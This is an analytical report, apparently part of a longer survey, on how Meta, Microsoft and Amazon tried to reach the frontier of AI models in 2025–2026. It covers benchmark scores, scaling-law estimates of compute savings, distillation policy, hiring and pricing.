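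Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers Meta hired from OpenAI's Zurich office, also denied that the three had received $100 million bonuses. Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Employees receive much of such a package as shares over several years, so its value depends on the share price and how long they stay.

Wired reported in August that two of the recruits had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. In October, Axios reported that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs in its AI organisation. The cuts affected the older research lab and the product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab, the small group of mostly new recruits building the next model. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company.

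That next model had the code name Avocado. CNBC reported in December 2025 that many employees had expected it by the end of the year, but that Meta now planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In March the New York Times reported another delay, to May at the earliest, because Avocado trailed the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, coding and writing. It was reportedly better than Gemini 2.5 but worse than Gemini 3, and Meta's managers had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini. But Meta released Avocado on April 8 as Muse Spark, according to LabIndex, a site that tracks AI models.

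### What the new lab changed

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points, against 18 for Maverick. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both at 57, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 53, scored higher. The comparison with Maverick slightly overstates the new lab's progress, because Spark is a reasoning model and Maverick is not. Part of the 34-point gain came from reasoning training, which had already helped every leading developer and which Meta had been late to adopt.

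Meta also reported a result that bears more directly on its pre-training. The team had rebuilt the network design, the training procedure and the selection of data, and wanted to know how much compute the new recipe saved. To find out, it trained a series of small models of increasing size and fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's error to its training compute. Such curves usually have the form

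L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the error in predicting text, C is the compute, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α come from the fit. One then takes the error of the old model, L\*, and solves for the compute at which the new recipe would match it:

C\* = (A / (L\* − E))^(1/α)

The saving is the old model's actual compute divided by C\*. Meta put the saving over Maverick at more than tenfold. A tenth of Maverick's training compute is about 2.2 × 10^23 operations. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak could perform these in about six and a half days.

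The result is probably robust to errors in the fit. With a typical exponent α of 0.15, misjudging the distance between L\* and E by 5 per cent changes the compute figure by about 40 per cent, which is small compared with a factor of ten. Maverick's level is also low enough that the small models need not have been far below it, so Meta did not have to extrapolate far.

It is less clear what the figure means for Meta's position. Maverick was a weak baseline, and a recipe ten times better than a bad one can still be behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't publish theirs. Training methods had also improved across the field. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that kept pace with the field would have cut its compute needs by a factor of 2.8 in the year between the two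 releases, leaving a factor of about 3.5 for Meta's catching up. A scaling law for the base model also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in coding and agents.

Some of the saving may come from training on other companies' models. Bloomberg reported in December 2025, citing unnamed people, that TBD Lab was training Avocado partly on the outputs of three open-weight models, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. If so, Spark benefited from other companies' compute, which a count of Meta's own operations leaves out. A count for Maverick similarly leaves out the compute used to train Behemoth, which Maverick learned from. Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen were all well short of the frontier, so copying them cannot by itself have taken Meta to fourth place, but it might have saved the new team months of early experiments.

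Spark also used fewer output tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, at 58 million compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Opus 4.6. Meta had penalised long reasoning during reinforcement learning, which led to shorter solutions.

The model's weaknesses were mostly in multi-step work. On GDPval-AA, the set of professional tasks that the index then used, Spark had an Elo rating of 1,427, against 1,676 for GPT-5.4. By the standard Elo formula, judges comparing the two would prefer Spark's work about one time in five. Spark also trailed GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and even the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a test of work in a computer terminal. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, Spark scored 42.5 and its main rivals about 76, according to daily.dev.

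Spark did better on tests of knowledge. It scored 89.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.7 to 94.3 per cent for the three leaders, and came first on a hard test of health advice (Fortune, 2026). Meta acknowledged Spark's gaps in coding and long agentic tasks. According to *Life After Llama*, the company presented Spark as proof that its redesign worked and as a basis for larger models.

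### From Spark to Wonder

Meta then released new versions quickly. The table counts months from June 30, 2025, the date of Zuckerberg's memo. Only scores on the same version of the index are comparable.

| Meta model | Release (2026) | Months since the lab's founding | Score | Leader at the time | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | 9 | 52 | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 | 4.0 |
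| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | 12 | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 4.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 13 | 57 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | 4.1.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | September 2 | 14 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 4.1.1 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 12 | 15 | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 4.3.2 |

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) rates the new version level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) put Meta level with Claude Fable 5, which was less than three months old. Only Meta's partners could use that version, but the one on general sale scored only a point lower, at 61. It had improved most on agentic tasks, where the first Spark had been weak. It cost $0.55 per task, compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same score.

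Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full followed on October 12. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), they have larger base models than Spark, and the company trained them at Prometheus, its new gigawatt-scale data centre. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reported 56 points for Wonder Full. That was three more than GPT-6 Astra, and only Opus 5.5 scored higher. Press reports gave the ordinary Wonder 52.

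Outside tests partly supported Wang's description. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports that Vals, another testing firm, ranked Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several others. However, Meta offered Wonder Full only to subscribers of Muse Code, its programming tool, while any developer could pay for access to the ordinary Wonder.

### How parity shrank in four weeks

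By November Muse Wonder's score was 44, but on a new version of the index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, the firm introduced version 5 on October 27, and Opus 5.5's October score of 58 was on version 4.3.2. Opus 5.5 also scores 58 on version 5, which makes the change easy to miss.

Of four models with known scores on both versions, Opus 5.5 stayed level, GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, Gemini 4 Argon fell from 53 to 50, and Wonder fell from 52 to 44. Artificial Analysis ranked Argon highest among models from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic, so Wonder Full can have scored no more than 50 on the new version. Its gap with Opus 5.5 therefore grew from two points to at least eight. The ordinary Wonder was also behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46.

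Something similar had happened in June, when the firm shifted version 4.1 towards agentic work. Muse Spark dropped from 52 to 43, while GPT-5.4 dropped only from 57 to 51, widening the gap from five points to eight. This pattern might suggest that Meta prepares its models for the published tests and that they do worse when the tests change, which is a natural suspicion after Llama 4. Version 5 also included FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that its makers launched two weeks after Wonder came out and whose tasks they keep private.

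But tuning for public tests can't be the whole explanation, because Meta also did well on some private ones. In September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of private tests to 40 per cent, Meta still ranked third among developers. Spark 1.3 came fourth on AA-Briefcase, the private set of business projects. In November Wonder matched GPT-6 Astra, at about 68 per cent, on a private test of office automation. Meta's models may be weaker in science and difficult coding, which count for more in version 5. Version 5 also halved the weight of GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long documents and which Wonder Full led with 33 per cent.

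Meta had anticipated the criticism. Its Wonder announcement compared scores on the kinds of task Meta had focused on after pre-training with scores on other kinds. At any given score on the first group, Wonder Full did better on the second than Spark 1.3's results would predict, which Meta attributed to the larger base model. The version 5 scores offer some support for this, since Artificial Analysis' *Meta* gives Wonder 44 and Spark 1.3 37. But Meta's comparison covers only its own models, so it doesn't show whether Wonder generalises as well as Claude.

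On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 points, 21 more than Wonder and at least 15 more than Wonder Full. If Wonder Full scored exactly 50, it was already eight points behind Opus 5.5 on the new tests, and Fable 5.2 widened the gap by seven. The near-parity of October, which had never existed on the harder tests, had lasted four weeks. The gap is hard to convert into months because the firm's index, unlike the ECI, has no steady rate of progress.

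### Cheaper models and closed weights

Meta did better with a small model, Muse Ember, whose results Artificial Analysis published on the day Fable 5.2 came out. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts it level with Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.14 per task compared with Haiku's $0.41. Ember has the same basic prices per token as Haiku but uses about a third as many output tokens, so its lower cost is partly due to efficiency. It declined to answer 64 per cent of the questions in a knowledge test, which gave it a low rate of false answers but also the lowest accuracy of the similar models compared.

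Meta's largest models are worse value. Wonder scores 44 points at $6.95 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at $1.27. A customer who wants the best result for the money has little reason to choose Wonder for general work, though Ember may well suit cheap, routine tasks. But Meta can reach people without winning such comparisons. Its personal assistant, also called Muse, reached the top of Apple's App Store in September, before Wonder existed.

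The new lab also abandoned the open-weights policy that had made Llama popular. Muse Spark was Meta's first model without open weights, and at launch people could use it only in Meta's own products. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that the company first sold access to its models in July, when it released Spark 1.1. Zuckerberg had hinted at this change in policy in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

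Meta has not given up open models entirely. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 35 points, against 14 for Maverick on the same version, but found it behind a slightly smaller Qwen model on agentic tasks. Wang told Fried that Meta was "still committed to open source" but wouldn't say whether the company would open the Wonder models. Meta's shift away from open models matters to other late entrants because it had been one of the few rich companies whose best models they could download and study.

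### New people, new methods or more money

Meta went from a failed release to within two points of the leader in about eighteen months, at least on the tests of the time. Google needed two years, even though the frontier barely moved for much of that period. Three explanations are plausible, and Meta's executives have a stake in all of them.

The timing of Meta's progress and the new hires' expertise suggest that they made a difference. Several of the first recruits had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI or Google. Meta had released no reasoning models before they arrived, and nine months later it had one in fourth place. This does not show that Meta had to pay anyone hundreds of millions of dollars. By early 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek had published a workable method for building reasoning models, which was available to Meta's existing staff. The new lab also inherited Meta's engineers,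 data and chips, and most of the people who ran those systems had been there for years.

Meta itself emphasizes methods. It says it rebuilt its entire training system, and the tenfold saving in compute is the best quantitative evidence for any of the explanations. But the new methods arrived with the new hires. Nobody knows whether the Llama team would have found the same improvements with nine months, no deadline and permission to start again, because Zuckerberg gave that freedom to the newcomers instead.

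Money explains Wonder better than it explains Muse Spark. Forlini reports that Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 is 101 per cent higher than in 2025. Hardly any of the additional money can have helped Spark, which came out in April, because buildings and chips take time to order, install and connect. Wonder needed larger base models and a new data centre to train them in, and without that investment Meta might have been stuck at Spark's level. But Wonder also benefited from six more months of work on methods, and Llama 4 had already shown that 100,000 H100s don't guarantee a good model.

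Meta's case alone cannot show how much each cause contributed to the improvement, because the company changed its staff, methods and chip supply within the same fifteen months. The causes also depend on one another, since the recruits came partly for the chips. The scaling-law comparison comes closest to a controlled experiment, because it measures how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same performance. This separates the effect of the recipe from the effect of having more chips, but not from the effect of the people who wrote it. To separate the recipe from the people, Meta would have had to give its old team the same time and freedom as the new one.

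## Microsoft: in-house models trained without other companies' outputs

For several years Microsoft could sell frontier models without building any. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019, ran OpenAI's models in its Azure data centres and used them in its Copilot assistants. Its effort to build its own models became serious in March 2024, when it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection AI. Reuters reported that Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. This was one of the first licence-and-hire deals, five months before Google made one with Character.AI. Two weeks before the Microsoft deal, Inflection had announced that its newest model reached 94 per cent of GPT-4's average performance with 40 per cent of the training compute. Suleyman made a similar claim about a Microsoft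 model two and a half years later.

### What the contract with OpenAI allowed

The OpenAI contract at first restricted the new team. Suleyman said in November 2025 that it had barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) on its own, and had capped the size of the models it could train. Under new terms the two companies had signed a few days earlier, Microsoft could pursue such AI alone or with other partners. A cap would still apply if it used OpenAI's technology to do so, but the companies described this cap as far above the size of the leading systems at the time.

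The new agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Microsoft could use OpenAI's research, defined as the confidential methods behind the models, until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved general intelligence, whichever came first. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, the companies amended the partnership again in April 2026, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and letting OpenAI serve its products through any cloud provider. A non-exclusive licence lets OpenAI offer its models to Microsoft's competitors, but doesn't in itself reduce what Microsoft can use.

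No other late entrant had such rights. A team that can read a leading lab's confidential methods can skip many of the experiments that failed there, even if it never trains on the lab's outputs. Microsoft's models are therefore a fair test of whether a company can do without distillation. But because outsiders don't know how much Suleyman's researchers used this access, the models are weak evidence on whether a company can also do without a leading lab's know-how.

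### From MAI-1-preview to MAI-Thinking-1

*Microsoft strikes out on its own* points out that Microsoft's earlier models had relied on other companies' work. The small Phi models learned from the outputs of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Microsoft made MAI-DS-R1 by training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 a little further. In August 2025, Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI, released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house. It was a mixture-of-experts model, which *MAI-1* says was trained on about 15,000 H100s. It entered the LMArena leaderboard in 13th place, behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

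Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1, its AI division's first reasoning model, on June 2, 2026. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes a base model, MAI-Base-1, with 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active. Microsoft pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, papers and news, then trained it on another 3.55 trillion chosen mainly to strengthen science, mathematics and coding. The company used 8,192 GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip about two and a half times as fast as an H100. In theory, that cluster was only about a third more powerful than the one used for MAI-1-preview.

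Many ideas that improve small models help less as models grow. The team therefore tested each design idea on a "ladder" of small models of increasing size, the smallest with 365 million active parameters. It measured each idea's efficiency gain with the same kind of scaling law that Meta used to compare Muse Spark with Maverick. A gain of 1.3 means that the old recipe would need 30 per cent more compute to match the new one. The team also calculated the gain using training time instead of compute, and sometimes got the opposite answer. For instance, putting experts in every layer of the network instead of every other layer scored 1.03 on compute but 0.82 on time, because Microsoft's software ran those layers inefficiently. The team therefore kept experts in every other layer for MAI-Base-1.

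After pre-training, Microsoft used reinforcement learning over thousands of steps to train three specialist models: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and the use of software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them into a single model. The base model had seen no worked reasoning from other models, so it had to learn reasoning from the scores on its own attempts.

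### What the refusal to distil covers

Microsoft gave two main reasons for avoiding distillation. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) argues that distillation is faster but produces a model that is tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. Suleyman gave a commercial reason in the keynote published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), where he called "zero distillation" critical because it gave business customers a model whose data they could trace and trust.

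The commercial reason is easier to accept. A bank or hospital may well prefer a supplier that can account for its training data, particularly when OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. The argument about adaptability is plausible but would need a controlled test. That would mean training two models from the same base, only one of them on a stronger model's answers, and comparing how well each improved with further training.

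Microsoft applied the rule more strictly than the word "distillation" requires. It did not deliberately include text written by language models in the pre-training data, and it tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. It also excluded Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data sets. But the filter can't have caught everything, since the data included web pages up to September 2025 and public code up to June 2025, by which time people were publishing large amounts of AI-written material.

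The rule still allowed Microsoft to use other companies' models and ideas. Microsoft used a small Qwen model from Alibaba to find documents with nearly the same meaning, so that it could discard the surplus. It also used language models to select which parts of some web pages to keep, but they could not add any words. From published reports, it took the pattern of attention layers in Google's Gemma 3 and Nvidia's method of compressing data between experts. It also used OpenAI's public tokenizer. MAI-Thinking-1 is evidence that a company can build a good reasoning model without training on a rival's answers, though Microsoft did rely on work that rivals had published.

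### How far behind MAI-Thinking-1 was

Microsoft reported that MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks drawn from real projects, and described this as level with Claude Opus 4.6. The model also scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. In a blind test on 1,276 tasks, professional raters working for the data company Surge preferred its answers overall to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. With that many tasks, even a 53 to 47 split would be unlikely to arise by chance, so the preference could be real but small.

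Measured from February 2026, when Anthropic released both Claude models, Microsoft's lag was about four months at the announcement. OpenAI had already reported results at Opus 4.6's level on SWE-Bench Pro in December 2025, when it gave GPT-5.2's score as 55.6 per cent, along with a perfect score on AIME 2025. Measured from the date a frontier model first reached these scores, Microsoft's lag was nearly six months at the announcement and eight months by August 12, when it opened a public preview.

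AIME 2025 is a weak test for a 2026 model, partly because the questions had been online since early 2025. Microsoft removed copies of public tests from its training data but acknowledged that its methods were imperfect. The model's 94.5 per cent on AIME 2026 is better evidence, because students sat that competition after Microsoft had finished collecting its web pages. The two scores are close, so leaked questions probably didn't account for much of the AIME 2025 score.

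The coding result needs more caution. On the same day, Microsoft announced MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model with just 5 billion parameters, and reported that it scored 51 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. That is within two points of both MAI-Thinking-1 and Opus 4.6, though the small model is surely not nearly as capable as Opus in general. Practice on similar tasks evidently raises scores on this benchmark a good deal, so MAI-Thinking-1's matching Opus 4.6 on it is weak evidence of its other abilities. Across the full range of tests, Microsoft claims more modestly in its technical report that MAI-Thinking-1 was competitive with Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-priced model. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* noted that nobody had yet published an independent evaluation.

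### How much compute the base models took

Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2 on October 15, 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and Microsoft trained it on 16,000 GB200s for 38 days in August and September. Each base model's training compute can be roughly estimated as six operations per active parameter per training token.

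| Base model | Active parameters | Tokens | Chips | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-1 | 35 billion | 30 trillion | 8,192 GB200s | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| MAI-Base-2 | 80 billion | about 50 trillion | 16,000 GB200s | 2.4 × 10^25 |

The extra 3.55 trillion tokens would raise the first figure to about 7 × 10^24. The second depends on the token count, which one can check against the hardware. In 38 days, 16,000 chips with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second each could perform at most 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Training on 50 trillion tokens would have used about 18 per cent of that, which is low but believable for a model with so many experts spread over so many chips.

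These runs are small for a company as rich as Microsoft. Training MAI-Base-1 took about a sixth as many operations as Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. MAI-Base-2 took roughly as many as outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. If a GB200 costs $4 an hour to rent, the 38 days of training cost about $58 million, or 0.03 per cent of Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026. The chips were equivalent to about 40,000 H100s, while OpenAI alone had access to the equivalent of some 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning raise the total cost, perhaps to several times that of the training run. Even so, Microsoft was spending far more on capacity for its customers, including OpenAI, than on its own models.

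The second model improved much more than expected from the additional operations. Microsoft measured its compute efficiency at 6.3 to 12.7 times that of MAI-Base-1, depending on the test. One reason was that Microsoft's engineers rewrote the software for the expert layers, which raised these layers' use of the chips' capacity from 24 to 35 per cent. This made it practical to put experts in every layer, the design the team had rejected for MAI-Base-1. Microsoft also adopted Muon, a newer method of adjusting parameters during training.

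New researchers may also have helped. GeekWire reported in March 2026 that Ali Farhadi, who had just stepped down as chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, was joining Suleyman's team with two colleagues, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. The institute is a non-profit that publishes the weights, data and code for its language models, so its researchers knew every stage of training. They had also learned to work with far fewer chips than the large companies. They arrived less than three months before Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1, probably too late to change that model much, but in time to influence MAI-Base-2. Microsoft had also recruited about two dozen people from Google DeepMind by July 2025, according to press reports.

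### Whether MAI-Base-2 beat OpenAI's base model

On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told a staff meeting that Microsoft now had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and had trained it with a quarter of the compute. *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (凤凰网, 2026) relays his remarks from Business Insider. Microsoft had made the comparison privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models, including the one behind GPT-5.6, code-named Spud. If Suleyman's ratio is right, OpenAI used about 10^26 operations to train Spud.

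The tests measured how well the models predicted text. Microsoft probably used its own, since its team relies on nearly 40 private sets of text, including internal Microsoft code and problems commissioned from experts. For MAI-Base-1, it combined the results into one score with fixed weights:

score = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × science and engineering + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × other languages

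Private texts have the advantage that no rival can have trained on them. But Microsoft's researchers had spent months keeping only the changes that improved this score, while OpenAI had presumably tuned its models for something else. The score is therefore likely to favor Microsoft.

A better comparison became possible five weeks later. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in an essay that all labs report one measure of pre-training progress (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure, log-perplexity, is the average surprise of a model at each token of a text it has not seen:

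log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Suleyman replied the same day with results on OpenAI's own evaluation set, which OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to use. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 and MAI-Base-1 scored 0.878, where lower is better. These scores mean that the new model gives the correct next token a probability of about 44 per cent, on a geometric average, compared with 42 per cent for the old one. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so the models were predicting the same units.

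This time, Suleyman placed MAI-Base-2 "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, after calling it better in October. The weaker wording suggests that MAI-Base-2 has little or no advantage on OpenAI's data. A rough tie would still be impressive if Microsoft used a quarter of the compute. But Microsoft finished pre-training in September, whereas OpenAI must have finished before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

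Meanwhile, OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8, and one scored about 0.76. The gap between that score and MAI-Base-2's 0.819 is as large as the improvement from MAI-Base-1 to MAI-Base-2. Microsoft achieved that improvement with nearly four times as many operations, each worth 6.3 to 12.7 times as much, which was equivalent to a 24- to 48-fold increase in compute under the old recipe. Under a scaling law, each further drop of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Microsoft may find such gains again, but it would need an even larger increase to match OpenAI's best score.

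Suleyman also told staff that the new model needed a twelfth of the compute of a DeepSeek model. Microsoft's published range for the comparable model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, was 4.2 to 12.3 times less, depending on the test, so he had chosen the most flattering end. A large saving over DeepSeek is also not unusual. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up, which doesn't have a large supply of chips, matched the same DeepSeek model with about 50 times fewer operations, at a cost of roughly $500,000. Open-weight base models are useful for measuring progress because anyone can download them, but beating them doesn't place a company near the frontier.

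### From a base model to a product

Prediction scores measure only pre-training, the first stage of development. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 29 points higher than GPT-4. Nearly all of that gain must have come from later training, especially reasoning training. A change of tokenizer between the two models may distort the curve a little, and OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluation set is small. Since GPT-5.3, OpenAI's pre-training has been improving quickly again.

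A second estimate of later training's role is smaller but still large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Newer ones still had higher ECI scores, and the scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). So roughly half of the progress came from work done after pre-training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

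Microsoft therefore had the materials for a strong product in October, but it still had to train its base model into an assistant, the stage in which OpenAI and Anthropic had the most practice. It had taken only one large reasoning model through the full process. A month after announcing MAI-Base-2, it still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its model for complex reasoning. A base model that ties with GPT-5.6's could become a better or a much worse assistant than GPT-5.6, depending on the quality of the practice tasks and their scoring, and on the amount of reinforcement learning.

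### Catching up or a cheaper target

Microsoft promoted the models it released on November 17 mainly on price. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), MAI Code 2 reaches 98 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40 per cent of the price, and 96 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's quality at 5 per cent of the price. A smaller model for finding security flaws beats GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at less than 2 per cent of the cost per task.

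Stating a model's score as a percentage of a rival's makes the difference in quality look smaller than it is. If Opus 5.5 solves 85 per cent of a set of tasks, a model with 96 per cent of that score solves 81.6 per cent. It therefore fails on 18.4 per cent of tasks instead of 15, or nearly a quarter more often. MAI Code 2 costs 95 per cent less per task, so even with failures on an extra 3.4 per cent of tasks, it is the better buy unless a failure costs more than 28 times as much as running Opus on a task. If Opus costs $10 per task, the break-even point is $280, or a few hours of a programmer's time. That would favour MAI Code 2 for most routine work, but not for a change to a payment system. The gap may also widen on other tests. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) describes a "cliff" in the model's results on SWE-Atlas, another coding benchmark.

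Suleyman told CNBC in April 2025 that Microsoft's strategy was to "play a very tight second", because building a model three to six months after the leaders costs less. MAI-Thinking-1 came close to this, trailing the leaders by about six months on the tests where it did best. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* argues that most tasks don't need the best general model and that a smaller one trained for a particular product can match it. Microsoft and its customers train such models by reinforcement learning in practice environments built from their own work. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* reports that a model tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 with up to ten times the efficiency, though that figure is projected from list prices and model sizes rather than measured costs.

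This strategy makes sense for Microsoft because it runs AI features for a huge number of office workers and programmers, and every request it moves from a licensed frontier model to a small one of its own saves money. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* similarly describes the benefit as better economics and more control over the technology. But the strategy also relies on another company's frontier model for difficult cases. Microsoft's system for finding security flaws, which took first place on a leading benchmark in July, sends up to 90 per cent of its tasks to a small MAI model and the hardest 10 per cent to GPT-5.4.

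MAI-Base-2 fits less well with a policy of following the frontier cheaply. Microsoft could have used its efficiency gains to train a model as good as the last one for a fraction of the cost. Instead, it used some of them to train a much larger model, with more than twice the active parameters, which it is unlikely to have done just to serve Excel users more cheaply. Microsoft is probably pursuing both aims, selling small models now while it builds up to a frontier model of its own. It has made faster progress on the small models. A frontier model is also less urgent for Microsoft than it was for Meta after Llama 4, because the OpenAI licence lets Microsoft keep running Copilot on OpenAI's models until 2032 if MAI-Base-2 leads to a disappointing product.

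## Amazon: the Nova models and Ergo

Amazon, like Microsoft, could sell frontier models without building any. It has invested in Anthropic since 2023, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to Claude and many other models through its Bedrock service. Amazon plans more capital spending for 2026 than Google, Microsoft or Meta, but none of its models has held the ECI record. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who runs the company's model and chip teams, admitted that its models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work, according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. It is less clear whether Amazon had seriously tried to reach the frontier.

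### The Nova models

Amazon launched its first Nova models in December 2024, after nearly two years of speculation about whether it would compete. Goldman (2024), in *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan*, describes a strategy based on low prices. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, stressed the cost of compute and argued that no single model would suit every task. Amazon reported that Nova Pro, the best of the first models, scored 76.6 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. OpenAI had reported the same score for GPT-4o in May, so Amazon was about seven months behind on that test. By December OpenAI also had reasoning models, which were far better at mathematics.

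The Decoder's *Amazon plans new reasoning model to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic* cites a Business Insider report from early 2025 that Amazon planned to release a reasoning model by June. Amazon wanted the model to rank among the top five on outside tests of software development and mathematics, and to cost less than its rivals. The company was already advertising Nova as at least 75 per cent cheaper than other companies' models on Bedrock.

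Amazon's next release, in April 2025, was Nova Premier, which was not a reasoning model. LabIndex's *Amazon* gives it 19 points on the Artificial Analysis index, apparently on the same version of the index that gave Llama 4 Maverick 18. Amazon's largest model was thus about as good as Maverick, whose failure led Zuckerberg to hire a new team that summer. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) listed Amazon among five developers that had joined the American leaders "near the frontier", but the phrase covered a wide range of scores.

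Amazon released its first reasoning models, the Nova 2 family, in December 2025, six months after the target date and almost fifteen months after OpenAI's o1-preview. *Amazon Steps Forward*, published by DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board, reports that the flagship Nova 2 Pro equalled or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks in Amazon's tests. Artificial Analysis gave Nova 2 Pro 62 points on its index, which placed it outside the top five and behind Gemini 3 Pro, at 73. It was also more than seven months behind OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025 and scored about 65 on the same version of the index.

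Rohit Prasad, who then led Amazon's model work, rejected the comparison. "None of these benchmarks are real," he told Sources (*Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet*, 2025), and said he wanted "real-world utility". Prasad had a point about benchmarks that developers can prepare for. But The Information reported that Kiro, Amazon's tool for programmers, used Anthropic's models and not Nova at the time. Amazon's shopping assistant used both. Amazon's product teams had apparently not found Nova more useful in practice than its scores suggested.

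### The Adept team and the change of leadership

Amazon had tried to buy expertise early. In June 2024, three months after Microsoft's deal with Inflection, it licensed technology from Adept, a start-up building AI agents that operate ordinary software, and hired some of its staff. That December, according to GeekWire, Amazon built its AGI Lab in San Francisco around several dozen Adept employees and put Adept's chief executive, David Luan, in charge. The lab grew to about 80 people. Its main product was Nova Act, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

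The deal did little to improve Amazon's position at the frontier, partly because the Adept team worked on agents while other groups built the base models. Many of the recruits also left, including Luan in February 2026 and more than a dozen others from Adept. Amazon closed the San Francisco site that summer amid layoffs. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* quotes an Amazon spokesperson describing the cuts as "sharpening our focus". Amazon still sells Nova Act.

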